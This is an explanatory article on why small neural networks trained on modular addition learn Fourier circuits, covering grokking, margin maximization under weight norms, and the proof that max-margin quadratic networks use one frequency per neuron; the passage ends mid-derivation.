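# Why neural networks learn Fourier circuits for modular addition: margin, weight norm and program length

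## What do networks learn when they are trained to add numbers modulo p?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 is 2 more than 12. For a general modulus p, the task is to add two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and return the remainder after dividing by p, which a programmer can do in one line of code.

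Neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, can learn to add numbers modulo p from examples. When researchers examined small networks that had done so, they found that the networks turn each input into sine and cosine waves and combine the waves by trigonometry. This mechanism is called a Fourier circuit. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, for one simple kind of network, the network that separates right answers from wrong ones most widely for the size of its weights must consist of such waves. Modular addition is therefore one of the few tasks where we can say exactly which solution a preference for small weights selects, and check whether that solution is also the simplest in some other sense.

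### The task and the network

From here on, p is an odd prime unless stated otherwise. The full table lists all p × p input pairs with their correct answers, so it has 49 entries for p = 7 and 12,769 for p = 113. Some experiments train on the full table, while others train on a random part of it and test on the rest.

The network receives the number 3 as a list of p entries with a 1 in the position for 3 and zeros everywhere else, a format called one-hot. Nothing in this list indicates that 3 comes after 2, or that the symbols are numbers at all.

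The simplest network in this literature has one hidden layer, a row of neurons between input and output. Each neuron i holds three lists of p weights: u_i and v_i for the two inputs and w_i for the output. The one-hot inputs pick out the entries u_i(a) and v_i(b). The neuron adds them, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation), and contributes to the score of every possible answer c:

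score of c = Σ_i w_i(c) · σ(u_i(a) + v_i(b))

These scores are the logits, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit. Two activations recur below: ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and the quadratic activation, which squares its input.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the logits are from singling out the correct answers, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Many runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction of itself at each step. This limits the weight norm, which ordinarily means the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

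### Waves in a list of weights

A list of p weights, one for each number from 0 to p − 1, is a function that one can plot. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites it as a constant plus a sum of waves:

u(a) = m + Σ_k h_k · cos(2πka/p + φ_k), for k = 1, …, (p − 1)/2

The frequency k is the number of times the wave repeats as a runs from 0 to p − 1, h_k is its height, and φ_k, the phase, is its sideways shift. The rewriting loses no information, since one constant, (p − 1)/2 heights and (p − 1)/2 phases make p numbers, as many as in the original list. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, apply this transform to every input and output list of a trained network, the standard way to look for a Fourier circuit.

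For p = 7, the list (1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22) is a pure wave of frequency 2, though this is hard to see by eye. To measure how much of frequency k it contains, we multiply it entry by entry with cos(2πka/7), add up the products and multiply the sum by 2/7. (In general, we repeat this with sines and combine the two results by Pythagoras, but for this list the sines give zero.) The wave for k = 1 is (1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62). Its products with the list add up to 0, apart from rounding, and so do the products for k = 3. For k = 2 they add up to 3.5, and 3.5 × 2/7 = 1.

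The list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a spike at a single number. Its transform has a constant of 1/7 and a height of 2/7 at every frequency. The transform therefore helps us interpret a trained network, because weights that single out individual numbers spread over all frequencies, while weights that place the numbers on a circle concentrate at one.

### Why a cosine can add

Put the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and since a full turn leads back to the start, the circle takes care of the remainder by itself. Reading off the answer relies on one identity:

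(a + b) mod p = the c that maximizes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This holds for every k from 1 to p − 1. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at whole turns, so k(a + b − c) must be a multiple of p. Because p is prime and does not divide k, it must divide a + b − c, which is true for exactly one c between 0 and p − 1.

With p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2. The row for k = 1 shows the cosine for each candidate c, and the other rows show the same for the two remaining frequencies and for all three together.

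| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Any single frequency is enough to pick the correct answer. At p = 7, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.62. The high-scoring wrong answers differ between frequencies, so no wrong answer comes close to the correct one once the scores are added. Adding frequencies matters more for larger p, because the scores on a single frequency are closer together. At p = 113, the best wrong answers score 0.998.

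A network still has to produce a wave in a + b from separate waves in a and in b. The addition formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y shows that this requires multiplying functions of a by functions of b. A neuron only adds u(a) and v(b) before applying its activation, but a quadratic activation supplies the product, because (u + v)² contains the term 2uv.

### Other ways to get the same answers

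The Fourier circuit is still not the obvious choice. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways to work out what time it is five hours after nine: count up hour by hour, add and then subtract 12, remember the answer, or picture a clock and turn the hand. All four would be easy to program.

Counting up takes repeated steps, which a single hidden layer can't perform, but it can easily memorize the table. Suppose a ReLU neuron's first list is 1 at one particular a and −1 elsewhere, and its second list is 1 at one particular b and −1 elsewhere. The sum is 2 for that pair and 0 or −2 for every other pair, so the neuron is active only on that pair, and its output list can select the right answer. A network with one such neuron per pair stores the full table.

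For any p, a network with four neurons can also add a and b and then subtract p if the sum is at least p. The lists may hold any numbers, so with u(a) = a and v(b) = b, one ReLU neuron can output s = a + b. Two more output ReLU(s − p + 1) and ReLU(s − p). Their difference is 0 when s is below p and 1 otherwise, so subtracting p times the difference from s leaves the remainder r. With a fourth neuron that always outputs 1, the network can give each c the logit 2cr − c². This equals r² − (r − c)², which is largest at c = r. For a = 5, b = 4 and p = 7, the four neurons output 9, 3, 2 and 1, and r = 9 − 7 × (3 − 2) = 2. But as written, some of the output weights reach 2p(p − 1), which is 25,312 for p = 113.

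A quadratic activation does not force a network to use waves either. Morwani and colleagues construct a quadratic network that answers every pair correctly although its weights are not concentrated on particular frequencies. Since the architecture permits several solutions that fit all the data, something about training must explain why the waves keep appearing.

### Grokking, and what was inside

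Interest in the task began with an oddity of timing. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Theirs was small, with two layers and about 400,000 weights. In their best-known run it saw half of the division table. It answered the training pairs almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, and then for a long time it did little better than chance on the other half. Only near one million steps did accuracy on the unseen pairs catch up. They named this delayed generalization grokking. (Division is close kin to the task here: multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo p is addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed.)

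On some tables, the network never generalized. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized the training examples, even when given 95% of the table. Of the training variations the researchers tried, weight decay helped most. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most of the alternatives. The researchers also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and saw the numbers arranged around a ring, but they did not work out what the ring was for.

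In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, using weight decay. It generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training data. A Fourier transform of its weights showed that it mainly used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four more runs from other random starting points settled on three or four frequencies each, which differed from run to run. The table above shows the reason for using several frequencies. The wave of frequency 14 gives 0.998 to an answer eight places away from the correct one, but the wave of frequency 35 gives that same answer −0.990.

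Interventions give stronger evidence than periodic weights alone, because a network can contain a periodic pattern without using it. A sum of five cosines in a + b − c accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, whereas deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the other components had been hurting the network's performance.

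Nanda and colleagues used the same tools to explain when test accuracy jumps. Memorized answers spread over all frequencies, so deleting the Fourier circuit's five frequencies should do little harm to a memorizing network and a great deal to the circuit. They tracked the effect of this deletion through training. The network memorized until about pass 1,400. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved and the weight norm fell. Test accuracy jumped in a final stage, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution and the norm dropped sharply. The jump thus marks the end of a gradual process. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still gives this as the standard account.

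Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, came from the other direction and wrote down weights that work. The network has one hidden layer and a quadratic activation, and all three lists of a neuron are cosines of one frequency k:

u(a) = cos(2πka/p + φ₁), v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + φ₂), w(c) = cos(2πkc/p + φ₃)

Squaring u(a) + v(b) and multiplying by w(c) produces a constant multiple of w(c) and eight other waves. The useful wave is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃), up to a constant factor. If every neuron satisfies φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, the phase in this wave is zero and all neurons raise the output for the same answer. The other terms have phases that vary from neuron to neuron, so they largely cancel when summed over many neurons. The cancellation is approximate when the phases are random, and accuracy improves as the network gets wider.

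Gromov then trained networks of this type and measured their phases. The quantity φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero, and the remaining phases gave cleaner cancellation than random phases would at the same width. He and colleagues later confirmed the role of the square by training a ReLU network for p = 23 and then replacing its activation. With x², the network still answered every pair correctly, but with plain x, which cannot multiply anything, accuracy fell to 4.1%, about chance level.

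Later work revised parts of this account. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some transformers average two points on the circle (the "pizza") instead of adding angles (the "clock"). McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the input weights of ReLU networks are closer to square waves than to smooth cosines, and that Gromov's phase relation is in place before the network generalizes.

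The role of weight decay is less settled than results from the 2023 transformer suggested. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularization to discourage overfitting. Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent without regularization, as did the million-step run of Power and colleagues. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that generalized on modular addition while their weight norm kept rising. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) explains some of the failures to grok: without weight decay, rounding errors in the loss calculation can wipe out the training signal and stop grokking after it has begun. Weight decay strongly pushes networks towards the Fourier circuit in many set-ups, but a falling norm cannot be necessary for them to find it.

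### Small weights and short programs

Nanda and colleagues speculated that weight decay pushes the network toward a general solution because it favours simpler solutions, and a memorizing solution becomes more complex with every additional training pair while a general one does not. Some of their side experiments fit this explanation well. For p = 53, where there are far fewer pairs to memorize, the network never got past memorizing with the original amount of weight decay, and needed five times as much to generalize.

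"Simple" in this argument means "small in weight norm", and the choice of norm matters. A network trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights instead of weight decay never grokked. Description length is an older and more general measure of simplicity that does not involve weights. It is the number of bits needed to specify an object in a stated encoding. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object or computes a function on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Switching to another universal machine changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

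Storing the answers for p = 113 takes about 87,000 bits, while a program that computes them by adding and taking the remainder fits on one line and hardly grows with p. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the memorized solution also had a larger weight norm than the finished Fourier circuit that replaced it.

It is harder to compare two solutions that both generalize. Adding the two numbers and subtracting p if the sum is at least p is about as short as a program for this task can be. It needs only four neurons, with very large weights in the form given above. Training instead produces the Fourier circuit, which uses cosines, several frequencies and matching phases. The question is whether a small weight norm selects the short program or another correct solution.

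## Why would training favour the network with the largest margin?

A small norm is not useful by itself, because a network whose weights are all zero has the smallest possible norm but gives every answer the same score. To see which correct solution a preference for small weights favours, we have to compare networks that separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. The margin measures this separation.

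### Margin relative to norm

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and f(θ; a, b, c) for the logit it gives to answer c. The margin is the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong logit, taken at the training pair where this gap is smallest:

h(θ) = min over (a, b) of [ f(θ; a, b, y) − max over c ≠ y of f(θ; a, b, c) ], where y = (a + b) mod p

If h(θ) is positive, the network answers every training pair correctly. When training uses only part of the table, the remaining pairs do not count towards the margin.

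Making all the weights larger can increase a positive margin without changing a single prediction. This is easiest to handle in homogeneous networks, where multiplying all weights by a positive number s multiplies every logit by a fixed power of s:

f(sθ; a, b, c) = s^ν · f(θ; a, b, c)

The exponent ν is the degree of the network. With one hidden layer and a quadratic activation it is 3, because the input weights enter squared and the output weights enter once. With ReLU it is 2. Doubling all the weights therefore multiplies the logits by 8 with the quadratic activation and by 4 with ReLU. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, break this scaling rule, so the theorems below do not cover the transformer that Nanda and colleagues examined. Biases (constants that many networks add before the activation) usually break it too. They cause no problem in the one-hidden-layer networks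 here, because adding a constant to every entry of u has the same effect as a bias.

Dividing out the scale gives the normalized margin:

h(θ/‖θ‖) = h(θ) / ‖θ‖^ν

Suppose ν = 3, network A has norm 2 and margin 8, and network B has norm 4 and margin 16. B has the larger margin, but its normalized margin is 16/4³ = 0.25, while A's is 8/2³ = 1.

Maximizing the margin at a fixed norm is the same problem as minimizing the norm at a fixed margin. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove this by rescaling. Take a network with normalized margin γ > 0. Multiplying its weights by h(θ)^(−1/ν) brings its margin to exactly 1, and its norm is then

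‖θ‖ / h(θ)^(1/ν) = γ^(−1/ν)

The norm needed to reach margin 1 falls as γ rises, so the network that needs the smallest norm also has the largest normalized margin. In the example, A needs a norm of 1 and B needs a norm of 1.59.

### Training with a small penalty

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as margins grow, even after the network has every training pair right. For one pair it equals

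log(1 + Σ_{c ≠ y} e^(−(logit of y − logit of c)))

which approaches zero only when the correct logit is far above all the others. Without a penalty, larger weights would always lower the loss of a network that is already correct. A penalty on the norm sets a limit:

L_λ(θ) = average cross-entropy + λ‖θ‖^r

With plain gradient descent, weight decay amounts to this penalty with the ordinary norm and r = 2.

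*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that as λ goes to zero, the normalized margin of a global minimizer of L_λ approaches the largest value the architecture can reach. The result holds for any norm, any positive r and any homogeneous network that can fit the data, whatever its depth or width. The paper states the result for two classes and extends it to many. Morwani and colleagues use the multi-class version for modular addition.

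For small λ, the objective behaves roughly like

e^(−γR^ν) + λR^r

where R is the norm of the network and γ its normalized margin. At a given R, a larger γ lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

A short calculation for the full table makes this precise. Let R and γ belong to a global minimizer, let γ* be the largest possible normalized margin, and rescale a max-margin network to the same norm R. Both networks now pay the same penalty, so the minimizer's cross-entropy cannot be the higher of the two. Once λ is small enough for the minimizer to answer every pair correctly, its worst pair alone contributes at least e^(−γR^ν)/(2p²) to its average. The max-margin network's average is at most (p − 1)e^(−γ*R^ν). Putting the two bounds together gives

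γ* − γ ≤ log(2p²(p − 1)) / R^ν

As λ shrinks, the penalty on large weights falls and the weight norm R grows without limit. If R stayed bounded, the cross-entropy could not go to zero, whereas a max-margin network with slowly growing weights brings the whole objective to zero. The normalised margin γ therefore approaches its maximum, γ*.

The minimizer may approach the largest normalized margin only when the penalty is very small. For p = 113, the bound's numerator is about 14.9, so guaranteeing at least 90% of the largest normalized margin requires the max-margin network of the same norm to have a margin of about 149, which means a cross-entropy below 10^−62. The bound is crude, and real minimizers may get that close at much larger penalties, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for the penalties people use.

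It also does not guarantee that training finds a global minimizer. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent finds one in polynomial time when the single hidden layer is infinitely wide. However, their proof requires differentiable neurons of degree 2. Neurons with a quadratic activation have degree 3, and ReLU is not differentiable at zero, so the proof covers neither of the two networks considered here. Still, widening the network can never lower the largest possible margin, because the extra neurons can have zero weights.

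### Training without a penalty

Some networks grok modular addition without weight decay, so an explicit penalty cannot be the only reason training favours large margins. Lyu and Li studied gradient descent without such a penalty. They assume a homogeneous network, a loss such as cross-entropy, and that the total loss at some point falls below log 2 (about 0.69), which guarantees that the network classifies every training example correctly. Their results for ReLU networks apply to gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

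From that moment on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. For a loss that is a plain sum of exponentials, the smoothed margin is log(1/total loss) divided by ‖θ‖^ν. The loss goes to zero and the norm goes to infinity. The example with the smallest margin comes to dominate the loss, so the smoothed margin and the true normalized margin converge. A rising norm, like that of the networks that generalized in *When Data Falls Short*, is therefore no evidence against margin maximization, since the unnormalized margin can grow faster than ‖θ‖^ν.

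Progress is very slow, however. The norm grows like (log t)^(1/ν), where t is training time. For ν = 3, doubling the norm multiplies log t by 8, so if the formula held exactly, a norm reached at t = 1,000 would not double until around t = 10^24. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Lyu and Li reached a normalized margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data with a constant learning rate. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012.

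Lyu and Li show that the smoothed margin levels off at a stationary point of the margin problem, also called a KKT point. At such a point, no small change to the weights can, to first order, lower the norm while keeping every example's margin at 1 or more. A stationary point is not necessarily the best solution.

Lyu and Li's result also left open whether the direction of the weights converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from the usual homogeneous layers by showing that the rescaled weights θ/‖θ‖ trace a path of finite length and so must converge. Their proof that the limit has the largest margin covers only special cases, such as deep networks without nonlinear activations.

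A stationary point can be a poor solution. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two ReLU neurons and two data points, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. Suppose that at the start of training one neuron is active on both points and the other on neither. The inactive neuron receives no gradient and never changes, so the active one must fit both points alone. Its input weights end up pointing midway between the data points. Scaled to margin 1, it has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, giving a squared norm of 8.

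Two neurons, each pointing at one of the data points, could achieve the same margin with a smaller squared norm of about 3.9. Training misses this solution even though a small move towards it would reduce the norm. The unlucky start happens with constant probability under standard random initialization, so it is not rare. If the two data points lie in nearly opposite directions, the ratio between the norm that training reaches and the smallest possible norm can be arbitrarily large.

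Vardi and colleagues also found that gradient flow always reaches the largest margin in fully connected networks without nonlinear activations. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the end point is a local optimum if no neuron's input is exactly zero on any data point, though a better solution may exist further away. They did not study quadratic activations, so the general results guarantee only a stationary point for the quadratic network on modular addition.

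### The choice of norm

The theorem of Wei and colleagues holds for every norm, but the max-margin network can depend on which norm is used. Morwani and colleagues use the L2,3 norm for the quadratic network. To compute it, they cube the Euclidean length of each neuron's weight vector, sum over neurons and take the cube root. The L2 norm, which weight decay reduces, uses squares and a square root instead.

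We can split a neuron whose weight vector has length ℓ into n equal copies that together produce the same output. A neuron with a quadratic activation has degree 3, so for each copy to produce 1/n of the output, its weights must be n^(−1/3) times the original ones. The sum of cubed lengths is still n × (n^(−1/3)ℓ)³ = ℓ³, but the sum of squared lengths grows from ℓ² to n × (n^(−1/3)ℓ)² = n^(1/3)ℓ². With eight copies, each weight vector is half as long as the original, and the squared L2 norm doubles.

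For a ReLU neuron, which has degree 2, each copy has length n^(−1/2)ℓ. The table gives the results for an original neuron of length 1.

| Activation | Degree | Length of each copy | Sum of squared lengths | Sum of cubed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 3 | n^(−1/3) | n^(1/3) | 1 |
| ReLU | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 1 | n^(−1/2) |

Ordinary weight decay thus favours few neurons in a quadratic network and is neutral in a ReLU network. The L2,3 norm is neutral in the quadratic network and would favour many small neurons in a ReLU network. Splitting a neuron into smaller ones leaves the norm unchanged when the norm's exponent equals the network's degree. Morwani and colleagues rely on this property because it lets a network spread its norm over equally good neurons in any proportion without reducing the average margin used in their proof.

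Using many neurons helps a network add modulo p, since the neurons cancel one another's unwanted waves and leave room for several frequencies. In a quadratic network, spreading the weights over more neurons can leave the L2,3 norm unchanged, but it raises the L2 norm needed to produce the same output. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues covers the quadratic network with the L2,3 norm, so it does not directly describe what is selected by ordinary weight decay, which penalises the L2 norm.

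### Grokking as a slow reduction of the norm

If small weights favour the Fourier circuit, the delay in grokking might be the time it takes for the weights to become small. *The Geometry of Grokking*, by Musat (2025), illustrates this with a two-weight model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its single training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and training starts from the weights (−1, 1). Within about ten steps the weights are near (0, 2), which fits the example but gets most other sums wrong. Weight decay then moves them slowly along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, where every point fits the example, to (1, 1), the point with the smallest norm. These weights add any two numbers correctly. This second phase takes a few hundred steps, or longer if the weight decay is weaker.

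Musat proved that larger networks behave similarly under squared-error loss when weight decay is very weak. Close to the set of weights with zero loss, the gradient of the loss points almost perpendicularly to the set. It holds the weights on the set but does not push them along it, so weight decay alone determines the movement along the set. The weights follow the direction in which the norm falls fastest among those that keep the loss at zero. Musat compared this prediction with the actual updates of small ReLU networks on modular addition, and the two agreed most closely during the period of delayed generalization. (The proof requires a smooth activation, which ReLU is not.)

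Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, independently reached nearly the same conclusion, and their proof includes the fast first phase. As λ goes to zero, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay. After a time of order 1/λ, it starts to drift along the set of solutions towards smaller norm. They stress that this result is only about optimization, so it doesn't guarantee that a smaller norm improves the answers on unseen pairs. Showing that for modular addition requires a separate argument about what small-norm solutions look like.

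Boursier and colleagues' proof assumes that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. This excludes networks that fit all their training data under cross-entropy, because Lyu and Li showed that their weights grow without bound. Boursier and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur with squared error unless there is weight decay. Gromov's networks look like a counterexample, since they grokked modular addition with squared error and no regularization.

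Kaifeng Lyu, Jikai Jin and colleagues proposed an account for classification in 2023. When the initial weights are large, training at first barely changes the neurons relative to their size and mostly adjusts how their nearly fixed outputs combine. The result, called a kernel solution, can fit the training data quickly and still generalize badly. Wei and colleagues constructed a task with d inputs, only two of which matter. Any kernel solution needs on the order of d² examples to learn this task, while the network that minimizes the regularized loss needs on the order of d.

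When the initial weights have scale α and weight decay λ is weak, training switches from the kernel solution to a max-margin one after a time of order (log α)/λ, according to the summary in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. Weight decay shrinks weights by a factor of e^(−λt), so weights of size α take a time of (log α)/λ to shrink to size 1. Boursier and colleagues add that without weight decay, the switch tends to come much later and be less sharp.

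### Features that form while the loss stays flat

These accounts concern training losses at or near zero. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan asked whether a network can also keep improving while its cross-entropy stays well above zero. It can in principle, because cross-entropy depends on confidence as well as correctness. A network that gets every training pair right by a small margin can still have a loss anywhere between zero and log p, the loss of a uniform guess.

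They trained 20 ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on 80% of the addition table for p = 31. They had chosen before these runs to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout that window, every network classified all training pairs correctly, and its training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%. Over the same updates, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

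The hidden neurons also changed during this time. The share of the variation in their outputs that depends only on a + b rose from about 2% to about 11.5%. (Even the max-margin quadratic network reaches only 40%, because squaring also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b.) The researchers also fitted new output weights to the hidden neurons at regular intervals, using only the training pairs. With these weights, the networks reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs by update 6,500, at least 3,000 updates before they did so with their own output weights, so the hidden neurons were computing useful features well before the original output weights could turn them into accurate answers.

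They also proved that such behaviour can occur. For every prime p of at least 101, there are starting weights from which a wide enough network goes from zero to perfect accuracy on unseen pairs while its training loss stays within 0.0201 of log p. In a second theorem, for large primes and a random 80% of the table, the loss stays within 5% of a chosen positive level, which can be arbitrarily low. Both theorems assume specially constructed starting weights, and neither shows that training from random weights reaches them.

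The training method was also unusual. Apart from weight decay, every update had a fixed length however small the gradient was, so the weights could keep changing while the loss stayed flat. Whether the loss stayed flat also depended on the settings. In a separate comparison, 9 of 10 one-layer networks met a stricter criterion at p = 23 and 4 of 10 did at p = 31, but none did at p = 47, 61 or 101. When the researchers replaced the update rule for the hidden layers of deeper networks with a more conventional normalized gradient, the networks still generalized, but their loss fell as they did so.

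The limit theorems do not apply to these runs. Lyu and Li's analysis begins once the total training loss is below 0.69, whereas the total over the 768 training pairs was above 1,100 throughout the window. Wei and colleagues' theorem concerns minimizers whose loss approaches zero. Networks can therefore develop features for modular addition, and generalize from them, long before training reaches the regime that margin theory describes.

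## How is it proved that the largest-margin network uses one frequency per neuron?

For most tasks, nobody can write down the network with the largest margin. But for modular addition with a quadratic activation, Morwani and colleagues found the largest possible margin and the form of every network that achieves it. Their proof uses little more than averages and the addition formula for cosines.

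### The theorem

The theorem covers the quadratic network without biases, which gives answer c the logit

Σ_i w_i(c) · (u_i(a) + v_i(b))²

The data are the full table, and the norm is the L2,3 norm. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, its largest possible normalized margin is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

Every network that reaches γ* has two properties:

- Each neuron, apart from unused ones with zero weights, has a single frequency k. Its lists are u(a) = λ cos(2πka/p + φ₁), v(b) = λ cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) and w(c) = λ cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), with the same height λ in all three and φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.
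- Each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

The theorem requires 24 neurons when p = 7, where γ* ≈ 0.017, and 448 neurons when p = 113, where γ* ≈ 0.00023. These margins are small only because the norm is fixed at 1. At p = 113, scaling a max-margin network up to a norm of about 16 raises its margin to 1.

Gromov had already written down these neurons, with the same relation between the phases. The theorem adds that no other kind of network with the same L2,3 norm has as large a margin between right and wrong answers.

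### An upper bound from averages

To prove that a network has the largest margin, we have to compare it with every other network of norm 1. We can do this all at once with an upper bound on the margin that holds for all of them.

Let g(θ; a, b) be the margin on a single input pair, the correct logit minus the highest wrong one. The margin of the network is the smallest of these p² numbers. The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, because all the weight can go on the smallest one. If q stands for a set of weights on the input pairs that are never negative and add up to 1 (a distribution), then

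γ* = max over θ of min over q of Σ q(a, b) · g(θ; a, b)

where θ ranges over the networks of norm at most 1.

Now fix any one distribution q. No network's smallest margin can exceed its average margin under q, so γ* is at most the largest average margin that any network achieves under q. Every choice of q thus gives an upper bound on γ*. To show that a bound is exact, Morwani and colleagues look for a network θ* and a distribution q* that fit together in two ways:

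- No network of norm 1 has a larger average margin under q* than θ*.
- q* puts weight only on input pairs where the margin of θ* is smallest.

A network θ* and a distribution q* over inputs are called a certificate pair if q* puts weight only on the inputs where θ* has its smallest margin, and no network has a larger average margin under q*. The first condition makes the average margin of θ* equal to its smallest margin. Any other network's smallest margin is at most its own average, which is at most the average of θ*, so θ* has the largest margin.

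A single certificate pair also constrains all the other max-margin networks. If another network has margin γ*, its margin is at least γ* on every input pair, so its average margin under q* is also at least γ*. Since γ* is the largest possible average under q*, the network's average must be exactly γ*, and so must its margin on every input pair to which q* gives weight. To find the form of all max-margin networks, we therefore only have to find the networks with the largest average under q*.

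For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues choose the uniform distribution, which gives each pair the weight 1/p². The symmetry of the task suggests this choice, since no pair is intrinsically harder than another. If we replace every a by a + 1 and every answer c by c + 1, the addition table stays the same, and reordering the weights to match does not change the norm.

### Replacing the highest wrong logit

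The average margin is still hard to analyze, because the highest wrong logit depends on all the neurons together. Suppose one neuron gives two wrong answers the scores 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each neuron's highest wrong score is 1, but both answers total 1, so the highest total is 1 rather than 2. We therefore cannot add up the neurons' separate margins to get the network's margin.

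Morwani and colleagues get around this by subtracting a weighted average of the wrong logits instead of the highest one. They call the result the class-weighted margin. For modular addition they give all p − 1 wrong answers the same weight:

g′(θ; a, b) = correct logit − (1/(p − 1)) · (sum of the wrong logits)

An average never exceeds the highest value, so g′ is at least as large as g, and the largest average of g′ is again an upper bound on γ*. The functions g′ and g are equal only if all the wrong answers tie, which is another requirement θ* must meet.

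In return, g′ is a plain sum over neurons. Let s be the amount that one neuron contributes to the average of g′ over the full table, and let S be the largest contribution that a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 can make. A neuron here has degree 3, so one of length ℓ contributes ℓ³ times as much as the same neuron rescaled to length 1. For a whole network this gives

average of g′ = Σ_i ℓ_i³ · s(neuron i rescaled to length 1) ≤ S · Σ_i ℓ_i³ ≤ S

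The last step holds because an L2,3 norm of at most 1 means that the cubed lengths add up to at most 1. Hence γ* ≤ S. A network can reach this bound only if each active neuron, rescaled to length 1, contributes the full amount S. We can therefore start by looking for the best single neuron.

### What a single neuron contributes

The wrong logits add up to the sum of all the logits minus the correct one. Putting this into the definition of g′ gives

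s = p/(p − 1) · average over (a, b) of (u(a) + v(b))² · (w(a + b) − w̄)

where a + b is taken modulo p and w̄ is the mean of the output list. Only the deviations of w from its mean matter, because adding a constant to w raises all logits equally. The best neuron has w̄ = 0, since a nonzero mean would use up length for nothing.

Expanding the square produces three terms. In the term u(a)² · w(a + b), we can hold a fixed and let b run from 0 to p − 1. The sum a + b then passes through every possible answer exactly once, so w averages to zero and the term vanishes. The term with v(b)² vanishes for the same reason. What remains is

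s = 2p/(p − 1) · average of u(a) · v(b) · w(a + b)

Next, we write the lists as sums of waves. Let A_k, B_k and C_k be the heights of the frequency-k waves in u, v and w, and let α_k, β_k and χ_k be their phases. If we hold b fixed, the frequency-k wave in w(a + b) is a wave of frequency k in a. Its product with a wave of any other frequency in u averages to zero over a, as in the earlier example with p = 7. The same holds for v, so a product of three waves has a nonzero average only if all three have the same frequency.

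For equal frequencies, the addition formula turns the product of the waves in a and b into half a wave in a + b and half a wave in a − b. The one in a − b averages to zero when we multiply it by the wave in w. The one in a + b leaves another factor of 1/2. (The constant parts of u and v drop out as well, so the best neuron would have no use for a bias.) Adding up the frequencies gives

s = p/(2(p − 1)) · Σ_k A_k · B_k · C_k · cos(α_k + β_k − χ_k)

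Morwani and colleagues derive the same sum in complex notation and give it as the reason a max-margin network must be sparse in frequency.

### Why one frequency beats several

A neuron of length 1 satisfies

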